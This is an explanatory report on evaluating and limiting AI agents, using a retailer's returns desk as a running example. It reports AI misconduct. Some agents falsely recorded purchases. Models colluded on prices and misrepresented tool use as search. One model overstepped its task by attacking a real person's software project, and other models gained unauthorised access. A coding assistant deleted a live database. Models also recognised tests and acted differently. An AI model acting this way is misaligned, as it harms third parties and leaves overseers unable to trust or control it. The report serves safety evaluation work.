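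In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports a more favourable view from Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs. Petersson said in June 2026 that the original vending business was running so well after six months that it had become a bit boring, and he doubted that people could do much better. He said shops and cafés were messier because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators. Petersson is judging his own product, and Lichtenberg gives no accounts to check his claims against. A Swedish café passed an inspection by labour authorities, which is independent evidence about working conditions but not about profit.

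Lichtenberg also describes a test in which about 25 journalists asked an agent to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter claiming that senior staff had approved a request. But it struggled when ordinary requests arrived together. It lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Tests like τ-bench, which give an agent one customer at a time, leave out this kind of load. The retailer could add it cheaply by running 25 simulated customers at once.

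Designers can add what they learn in the field to a simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version of the test includes dishonest suppliers, late or missing deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In a competitive version from August 2026, three models ran rival machines for a simulated year and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

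### Why field trials rarely give a failure rate

One real case proves that a failure can occur, but estimating how often it occurs requires the number of attempts, which these trials seldom record.

Suppose testers get one improper refund at the returns desk. If they made 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%. If they made 2,000, the upper end is below 0.3%. If a report describes the refund but omits the number of attempts, readers can't tell which case applies.

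The result also depends on who was trying. Let a be the share of customers who try to cheat, b the desk's failure rate with them, and c its failure rate with everyone else. The overall failure rate is

F = ab + (1 − a)c

If an agent fails in 20% of cases where the customer is trying to trick it and 0.5% of other cases, an office where half the customers are trying would see failures in about 10% of cases. A shop where 1% are trying would see about 0.7%. Andon Labs recorded several attempts at trickery on most days at each of its sites, and acknowledges that this may make the trials less realistic. The lower figure could still be too optimistic for a large retailer, because customers can share tricks that work and others may copy them.

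Without a control group, a trial can't separate the effect of openness from the effects of the model, the tools or chance. For comparison, the retailer could recreate each real case in the test environment with the same version of the desk, though that would take more planning than running an open trial alone. The open trials are better for finding conditions to test, such as an owner's name appearing in a new channel, than for measuring how much those conditions matter.

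### Success on real freelance projects

Despite these failures, the Remote Labor Index is strong evidence that real work is no longer out of reach for agents. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. It gives agents projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, and measures how often the agent's result is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

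Unlike the field trials, the index has a known number of attempts and a human standard for each one. It has also risen rapidly, so old field results may not apply to new models. The first real shop used Claude Sonnet 3.7, and even the agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on models from early 2026 or before.

The index uses real projects, but the setting is again closed. An agent receives a written brief and the project files, then submits a finished product. The index excludes work that requires talking with the client or cooperating with a team. Nobody changes the brief halfway through, sends a forged instruction or asks for a discount. The agent doesn't have to maintain the result for months afterwards, and a poor result doesn't affect the original client.

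For the retailer, a high score would be good evidence that an agent can produce a returns guide or a set of product images from a complete brief. It would be much weaker evidence that the refund agent can handle 25 cases without mixing them up while a supplier changes its terms. Most of the harmful inputs in the open trials came after the work had begun, from people or other agents that could see the agent's earlier responses.

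## Testing on recorded real use, and whether models recognise tests

A company that already runs an agent can test its next model on recordings of such inputs, a method known as replay. In June, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a version called Deployment Simulation. Because the inputs come from real use, the tester doesn't have to guess how often each kind occurs. The inputs also look less like a test, which matters because models often recognise tests and may then act differently.

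### How Deployment Simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model, after removing details that identify the users. In each one, pick a user message, keep everything up to and including it, and delete the rest, including the old model's reply.
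2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of failure that nobody has recorded before.
4. Classify the replies. A language-model grader with fixed instructions checks each reply for a particular failure. The share of replies that contain the failure is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

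If X is the new model and Y the old one, the forecast for failure c is

r(c, X → Y) = replies by X with failure c / all replies by X to Y's conversations

The graders make mistakes, but they make similar ones in the forecast and the measured rate. If a grader misses a third of all lies, both will be about a third too low, so comparing them is still fair.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, including invented facts, false claims about tools and hateful content. They finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

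OpenAI reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

A developer may mainly want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail. In 13 comparisons between one model and the next, the real rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

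Replay's lead over the difficult prompts comes from five comparisons, three of which concern extremist content. No model produced extremist content in response to the difficult prompts, so those prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, replay was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

A developer could instead assume that every failure rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 failures, but no better overall. It did best when the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. If the retailer's new model behaves much like the old one, replay may forecast its failures no better than last month's figures would.

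The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the artificial set-up. The set-up proved to be the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search in step 3 would have found it before that model's release.

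### The rarest failures replay can find

According to OpenAI, the method could not measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages in these experiments. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one failure on average, and none 37% of the time.

Noticing a new kind of failure takes more examples. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real replies and assumed that they would detect any new kind that occurred at least ten times. If so, the search could reliably find failures that occur in as few as about 1 in 35,000 replies. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 examples on average, and fewer than ten only about 0.5% of the time.

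A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore presents replay as an addition to tests with deliberately difficult or hostile input. The retailer has far fewer recordings than OpenAI. If it replayed 20,000 cases and found no wrong refunds, the upper bound on the rate of wrong refunds would be about 1 in 6,700, by the rule of three.

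### Replaying agents that use tools

A tester needs only the recorded conversation to replay a chat. Replaying an agent's work is harder because its next step may also depend on files, databases and websites that have changed since the recording. Connecting an unreleased model to the live versions of these could cause real harm.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. Whenever the agent makes a call, this tool simulator writes the result. The researchers gave it four aids:

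- the original run, so that an identical call can get an identical result
- a copy of the program code from the time of the recording, in which it can carry out many commands
- a database of calls and results from other runs
- read-only access to network services

They tested the simulator on about 120,000 recorded runs of coding agents used by OpenAI employees. A judge, also a language model, saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them; guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own recorded work with simulated tools, its failure rates were also close to the real ones.

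However, a simulated result can look real and still be wrong. At the returns desk, a simulated payment service could plausibly respond "refund completed" when the real service would have timed out. The comparison of failure rates also used the same model on both sides, which is when the original run helps most. Williams and colleagues note that it helps less when a new model takes a substantially different path.

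### Customers and products that the recordings leave out

The customers in a recording were replying to the old model. Suppose the old intake agent asked twice for an order number, and the customer wrote, "I already told you I haven't got it." A new agent that looked up the purchase by postcode would never have received that message.

Deployment Simulation limits this problem by generating only one reply, which nobody has to answer. In preliminary experiments, generating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. This result is reassuring for failures that fit into a single reply, such as an invented fact, but it is weaker evidence about failures that develop slowly, such as an agent giving in after a customer has argued for twenty messages.

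Customers may also send different requests to a new model. If it is better at reading photos, more people will send them. The ChatGPT study had to exclude conversations with attachments. Even while the same model was in use, failure rates often varied more from week to week than between models. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, but caution that changes to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation.

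A new product has no recordings of its own, so the researchers tested whether public ones would help, using 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in the WildChat collection. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. Forecasts based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In this test, general chats were a substitute for other general chats. They would be much less useful to a retailer opening its first returns desk, because they contain few suppliers' messages and no refund software.

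### When one agent departs from the recording

With several agents, a recording can stop being valid partway through a case. Suppose the retailer has this record of the leaking coffee machine:

1. The intake agent passes on the complaint.
2. The policy agent approves a refund.
3. The refund agent asks the supplier's agent for a credit.
4. The supplier's agent agrees, provided that the customer ships the machine back.
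5. The refund agent asks the customer to do so and holds the payment until the parcel arrives.
6. Six days later, the customer writes to ask where the money is.

The retailer now gives the refund agent a new model. At step 3, the new agent pays the customer immediately and tells the supplier's agent to expect a bill. The recorded reply at step 4 answers a request that the new agent never made. A real supplier's agent might have refused to pay, because the customer no longer has much reason to return the machine. Step 6 makes no sense either, since the customer already has the money. If the tester keeps feeding in the recorded messages, the test will measure how the new agent handles a conversation that could not have happened.

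This happens more often in longer cases. Suppose the desk's three agents take 12 actions in a typical case, and a new model would do something importantly different at 10% of them. If the retailer replaces the model in all three agents, the chance that a recording stays valid to the end is

0.9¹² ≈ 28%

If it replaces only the refund agent, which takes three of the actions, the chance is 0.9³, or about 73%. A recording stays valid only if the new model does what the old one did, so the retailer can't learn from the valid recordings alone what happens when the two differ.

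A better approach is to treat each action as a separate test, as Deployment Simulation does with replies. The tester gives the agent the true history up to that point, records its next action and stops. This shows what the new model does in situations that the old desk got into, but the new desk may get into different ones. Let h be a history, f(h) the chance that the new model fails after it, and d(h) how often it occurs. The forecast and the real failure rate are

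forecast = Σ d_old(h) × f(h)

real rate = Σ d_new(h) × f(h)

Suppose the new model fails on 15% of actions after a supplier has toughened its terms, and on 1% of all others. Suppliers had toughened their terms before 2% of the old desk's actions. The new desk gives in more easily, so suppliers toughen their terms more often, before 20% of its actions. The forecast failure rate is 0.02 × 15% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.3%. The real rate is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 1%, or 3.8%. The forecast is too low even though every recording is genuine and the test measures f(h) perfectly.

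Williams and colleagues found that this kind of error was modest in ChatGPT, where each conversation has one user and one assistant and the successive models were similar. They did not test recordings of several agents. The retailer could let a simulated customer and a simulated supplier take over once the new agent departs from the recording. It would then have to check that the simulations behave like the real customer and supplier. Comparing the simulated supplier's next message with the one the real supplier sent can help with this.

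### How often models recognise a test

Test recognition is when a model concludes, rightly or not, that it is being tested. Simplified environments offer many cues. In τ-bench, for example, the clock never moves and the simulated customers are unusually polite. Less obvious traces can also reveal a test. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on an agent it had placed in a closed environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

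Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. They also searched for any reasoning about how somebody might be checking its work.

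| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning about being checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

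On all three measures, replay was close to real use and far from the alignment tests. The first column shows what a model can work out when asked, which may be much more than it notices while working. The separate copy recognised nearly all the AIME problems as tests, often from their exam-style format, but the model solving them rarely reasoned about being checked. The figures in the other two columns may be too low, because a model can notice something without writing it down.

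Recognising a test distorts the score only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose the refund agent makes a wrong payment in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and 4% of the others. If it classifies 80% of test cases as tests, its measured failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4%, or 1.6%. If it classifies only 5% of real cases as tests, its real failure rate is about 3.9%. A test can also overstate the real failure rate, since an agent may be less careful with money it classifies as imaginary.

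### Telling the model that its target is real

The most serious example so far comes from a cybersecurity test AISI ran in July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. The model called the people it was targeting "personas". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access and no cyber safeguards, and that it went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model would have stopped with better information.

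Their experiment was a form of replay. In long runs, the harness replaces earlier work with a summary to keep the text short enough for the model. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described people as simulated. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary with simulated tools, and the researchers ran this 25 times for each number of statements they tried.

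The added statements did not lower the rate of attack. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only prepared one, so the true rate is above 89% with 95% confidence. When the researchers asked the model directly instead of letting it continue, about four statements were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack was outside its task and would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction, in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

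Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. So if a retailer asks its refund agent whether it would ever pay a forged claim, the answer is not a test of what the agent would do.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which is common in real projects. Another was that the date was 2026, which was the correct year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so supported continuing the attack. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks even when they reason badly, but they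 did not know enough about the training to confirm this.

To find out whether the July behaviour was a one-off, they also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
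|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

When models recognise a test, both high and low attack rates are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra usually stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to deployment.

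These figures can't be used to predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the tasks called for hacking, the cyber safeguards were off, and the July replays started from a run in which the model was already preparing an attack. The figures are still good evidence that missing information about the target was not the main reason Mythos 5 attacked, at least in this situation.

Testers also can't dismiss a harmful action because the agent wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation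 in 0.76% of its internal traffic. At that rate, agents at a desk handling 20,000 returns would show signs of doubting that the customer or the money was real in about 150 of them.

The retailer can measure whether signs of a test change how the agents on its own desk behave. It could replay the same recorded cases in two versions, one unchanged and one with obvious cues, such as a customer called "Test User 7" and a clock that never moves. If the failure rates differ, the cues change the agents' behaviour, and scores from the retailer's artificial tests are probably distorted in the same way. If the rates are the same, the agents may still react to other cues that nobody at the retailer has noticed.

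## Limiting deployment to what has been tested

Replay, better simulators and planted faults all make a test more like real use. The retailer can also restrict the desk's real work until it resembles the test. In the formula for the overall failure rate, F = (1 − e)p + eq, such restrictions reduce e, the share of cases outside the tested conditions, so the unknown failure rate in those cases, q, matters less.

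### Operating limits

Operating limits are the stated conditions under which a deployed system may act. Outside them, it stops or hands control to a person. The idea comes from automated vehicles, whose makers state an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which they designed the vehicle to drive itself. Pan and colleagues, writing about AI reliability in general, call the equivalent an operational envelope. It covers the intended users, the mix of inputs and the tools the system depends on.

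The returns desk might accept only written English complaints about goods that are worth up to $200 and come from suppliers whose agents took part in the test. Staff would handle photos, phone calls and more expensive goods. These limits keep whole kinds of input away from the system, but the retailer has to keep paying people to deal with them. The limits fail when the system can't detect that a case falls outside them. A car's sensors can detect snow, but a message written by a customer's own AI agent may contain no sign that an agent wrote it.

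These limits can also fail if they exist only as instructions to the model. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Pan and colleagues therefore want separate software, which the agent can't alter, to check each action before it takes effect. Such software can easily enforce a $200 limit, but "faulty goods only" is harder to enforce because somebody has to judge whether the coffee machine is faulty.

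### Fixed formats and approved partners

With a fixed format, agents fill in a form instead of sending each other free text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for the Australian government, includes an example that shows the benefit. A contractor asks a company's assistant for a trip to Sydney, and the assistant passes the request to a booking agent as free text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books business class from the wrong airport. With a form, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would have been empty, and the booking agent would have stopped to ask.

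A form leaves out any information it has no field for, such as the customer's remark that the leaking machine gave somebody an electric shock. It also fails when two companies interpret the same field differently. In another of the report's examples, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, and the supplier's agent reads the same record as 18 crates for 3 July.

A list of approved partners keeps out messages from agents that the desk hasn't been tested with. However, customers of unlisted suppliers have to wait for staff, and every new supplier has to be tested. The list fails if an approved supplier replaces its model but keeps the same name. The retailer can require notice of such changes by contract, but it can't detect them itself.

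### Caps and human approval

A cap on steps ends a run after, say, 15 actions. It prevents very long exchanges, such as the one where two agents kept answering each other for at least nine days. It also cuts off difficult cases that were going well, perhaps after the refund agent has paid the customer but before it has told the supplier. The harness therefore has to give a person the unfinished case and a list of what the agents have already done.

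Spending caps limit the damage the input can do without restricting the input itself. A cap of $200 per refund would still let the desk pay out $80,000 in a week with 400 returns, so the retailer also needs a cap on the total. An agent can also act on an outdated cap. Reid and colleagues describe a company that lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above the new one. It should have checked again before committing. An agent that can start other agents poses a similar problem, since those agents may keep running after somebody shuts down the first one.

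Human approval puts a person between the input and its effect. With 400 returns a week, two approvals per case and two minutes per approval, reviewing would take about 27 hours of staff time a week. People who approve hundreds of requests that are nearly always correct also tend to stop checking them. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer and asking for approval only when an action is unusual, is irreversible or has serious consequences.

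The retailer can plant errors to measure how well its reviewers catch them. If it puts 20 wrong refunds in the queue and staff catch 14, they miss 30%. A desk that gets 3% of cases wrong would still make a wrong payment in 0.9% of all cases, or more if the agents' real mistakes are harder to spot than the planted ones.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Some unfamiliar cases will satisfy every written rule. A detector can find them by comparing each new case with the tested ones. One method turns every message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If the nearest tested case is too far from the new one, the detector sends the new case to staff.

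A strict threshold sends staff many ordinary cases, while a loose one lets strange cases through. The method also misses small changes in wording that have large effects. A supplier's agent might replace "credit on receipt of the parcel" with "credit on inspection of the parcel". The two messages would have nearly the same embedding, but the retailer might wait weeks for its money.

### What deployed systems did in 2025

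*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how companies limit their agents. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in production and six in pilots. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use.

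Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agents take at most ten before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% had people check the output and 52% used a language model as a judge. The researchers say the systems rely mainly on human evaluation, though respondents could choose several methods.

Sixteen of the 20 systems in the interviews followed a set sequence of tasks. One agent that prepares insurance approvals looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to carry out each task but can't change the sequence. Other teams gave their agents read-only access, or had software check an agent's changes in a sandbox before they reached the live system. Some had a second model rate its confidence in each answer, then had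 experts check the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest.

The researchers found participants largely through their own contacts and events, and they advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for all companies. Even a random sample of 60 answers would have a margin of error of about 12 points around the 68%. The results also provide little evidence about agents that deal with other companies' agents, since 92.5% of the systems mainly served people.

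### Whether limits loosened in 2026

Users of coding agents do seem to give them more freedom. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, use of automatic approval rises from 20% among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. It also reports that the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the only cause.

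Evidence about companies is mixed. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from large organisations were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Wider use does not necessarily mean looser limits. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 developers and other technology professionals, which found that agent use had risen sharply but most organisations still limited agents' autonomy.

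One survey suggests that limits became tighter. Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share that let agents make some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Such a large fall in a month may be partly due to who answered, and the figure combines plans with practice. Over half of the 3,600 decision-makers in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) said that their AI could act on its own.

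Reid and colleagues also consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, and found in mid-2026 that customer-facing agents still worked within strict limits. Companies rarely connected several agents deliberately, and when they did, often only one was active at a time. None of these sources includes the 2025 question about steps, so they can't show whether the 68% has changed. Coding may be a special case, because tests catch many errors and programmers can restore an earlier version, whereas a retailer can't recover a wrong refund as easily.

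### One owner or many

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) is the Gradient Institute's guidance for teams in which one organisation controls every agent. It recommends testing the whole team in four stages: simple simulations, a realistic sandbox, a small pilot with extra supervision, and full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the stage before, the organisation should find out why before it continues. Rewording a prompt or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent.

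The 2026 report adds two settings in which no single organisation has control. The returns desk can be in all three at once:

| | One owner | Several owners with shared rules | No shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example at the returns desk | The retailer's three agents | Agents of suppliers under contract | A shopping agent that a customer brings |
| Who can set limits | The retailer | Each owner for its own agents, and the contract or platform for what passes between them | Each owner for its own agents only |
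| How to test | Run the whole team together | Test jointly, or simulate the partners | Assume a capable, hostile partner |
| Basis for trust | The retailer knows each agent | The shared rules | None, unless the partner can prove its identity and claims |

A desk can move from the first column to the third without the retailer deciding to move it. If a customer lets an AI agent write the messages, the desk is dealing with an agent it was never tested against, and the retailer has no reliable way to make customers disclose this.

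For agents in the last column, Reid and colleagues describe two options. The retailer can restrict what its own agents can do, or it can adopt voluntary standards through which agents prove who they are. The infrastructure for those standards is still immature, so a returns desk would have to rely mainly on restricting its own agents. The 2026 report lists measures that could work in principle and leaves the choice to each organisation. It doesn't measure how much each one reduces failures.

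### A release decision for the returns desk

Suppose the retailer has run 600 simulated cases within its limits and the desk got six wrong, or 1%. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be as high as about 2%, and simulated customers may be easier to deal with than real ones. The 2025 Gradient report proposes multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less well validated. The retailer chooses 3, so p is 3%. This choice is a judgement, which the retailer will have to check in the pilot.

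The retailer has already estimated that 5% of its cases are unfamiliar. Simple rules send the 3% that belong to known but untested kinds to staff. The other 2% are of new kinds. A detector catches half of them, and it also wrongly flags 10% of the familiar cases. Staff therefore handle

3% + 1% + 0.1 × 95% = 13.5%

of all returns. The agents handle the remaining 86.5%, including the 1% that are unfamiliar and undetected.

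A failure costs $150 on average, counting the wrong payment and the work of correcting it. Staff cost $8 per case and get 1% of cases wrong, which makes $9.50 in total. The agents cost $0.50 per case before failures. With the rules and the detector, the expected cost of a return is

0.135 × $9.50 + 0.865 × $0.50 + $150 × (0.855 × 3% + 0.01 × q)

| Who handles the returns | Agents fail on 1 in 5 unfamiliar cases | Agents fail on every unfamiliar case |
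|---|---|---|
| Staff only | $9.50 | $9.50 |
| Agents, all cases | $6.28 | $12.28 |
| Agents, with the rules and detector | $5.86 | $7.06 |

In the milder case the rules and the detector save only 42 cents per return. In the worst case they save over $5, and without them the agents would cost more than the staff. The retailer doesn't know which case applies, but with the rules and the detector in place the agents are cheaper than the staff in both.

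If a failure costs more than about $340, staff are cheaper even in the milder case with the limits. This is a reason to keep the $200 cap on the value of the goods.

The retailer then releases the desk in four steps:

1. The agents recommend a decision in 300 cases, and staff make it.
2. The agents settle 10% of the cases within the limits, and staff check every result.
3. The agents settle half of those cases, with the same checks.
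4. The agents settle all of them, and staff check a random sample every week.

Staged release doesn't remove any kind of input. It limits how many customers an unexpected failure can reach before somebody reacts.

To decide when to stop, the retailer needs to know at what failure rate the agents lose their advantage. They cost as much as staff when 0.50 + 150f = 9.50, which gives f = 6%. The rule should therefore distinguish 6% from the planned 3%. In a sequential test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the retailer keeps a running score. Each failure adds ln(0.06/0.03), or 0.69, and each success subtracts ln(0.97/0.94), or 0.031. The retailer stops the rollout if the score reaches +2.94 and moves to the next step if it reaches −2.94. These thresholds equal ln(0.95/0.05), and they keep the chance of either mistake at about 5% per step. In numbers of failures,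 the rule is:

| Cases checked in this step | Move on | Keep checking | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 to 8 | 9 or more |
| 200 | 4 or fewer | 5 to 12 | 13 or more |
| 300 | 8 or fewer | 9 to 17 | 18 or more |

If the true rate is 3%, a step takes roughly 270 cases on average. With 400 returns a week, the 10% step would last about eight weeks and the 50% step less than two.

Two further limits cover what an average failure rate misses. A single loss above $1,000 stops the desk at once. The retailer also pauses the desk if the rules and the detector send staff more than 75 cases in a week, up from the usual level of about 54. A jump like that could mean a supplier's agent has started sending its terms as images. For smaller warning signs, Pan and colleagues recommend responses that grow with the severity of the risk, from extra logging to asking a person, blocking the action or isolating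 the system.

The plan still has weak points. In the first step, suppliers' agents react to decisions made by staff, so the retailer can't learn whether they would push harder against its own agents. The 2025 Gradient report warns that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems, which appear when the supervision ends. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases will probably not appear during testing, and some errors are discovered late. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, the team behind the insurance agent learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delayed approvals. If the retailer changes the model in any of its three agents, it should go back to the first step, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

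### Whether narrow limits waste capable systems

Critics of narrow limits can argue that they keep agents from doing work they could handle. Reid and colleagues reported in 2026 that many systems don't get past the experimental phase because risk assessors won't approve behaviour that nobody can list in advance. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent until it fits the old approval process, which leaves it mainly narrow, procedural tasks. Anthropic's researchers concluded from the Claude Code data that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Agents have also become much better at carrying out whole freelance projects, so a limit that suited a 2025 model may be too strict for a newer one.

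Rabanser and colleagues point out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. The teams studied in *Measuring Agents in Production* deliberately gave up some capability in exchange for control, and their systems were still useful. Practitioners reported in interviews that agents which took minutes to respond were still ten times faster than people. The researchers think human involvement may last as a design principle even as models improve. But they studied only systems that had reached pilot or production use. Without a comparison group, they can't show that the limits caused the success or that looser limits would have led to failure.

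Much of the dispute is about what should justify loosening a limit. Reid and colleagues discuss a proposal to treat an agent like an apprentice, who earns more freedom through a record of good work. They object that nobody can hold an agent accountable for its actions the way they could an apprentice. An agent's record is also weaker evidence than an apprentice's, because an update can replace the model overnight.

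The retailer can decide on each limit separately by comparing what lifting it would save with what the extra testing would cost. Suppose 2% of its 20,000 yearly returns include photos, and agents could handle these as well as the others. Each would cost $0.50 + 0.03 × $150 = $5.00 instead of $9.50, so lifting the limit would save $1,800 a year. Preparing and checking 300 test cases with photos at $6 each would also cost $1,800, which the retailer would recover in a year. A chain with two million yearly returns would recover the same cost in about four days.
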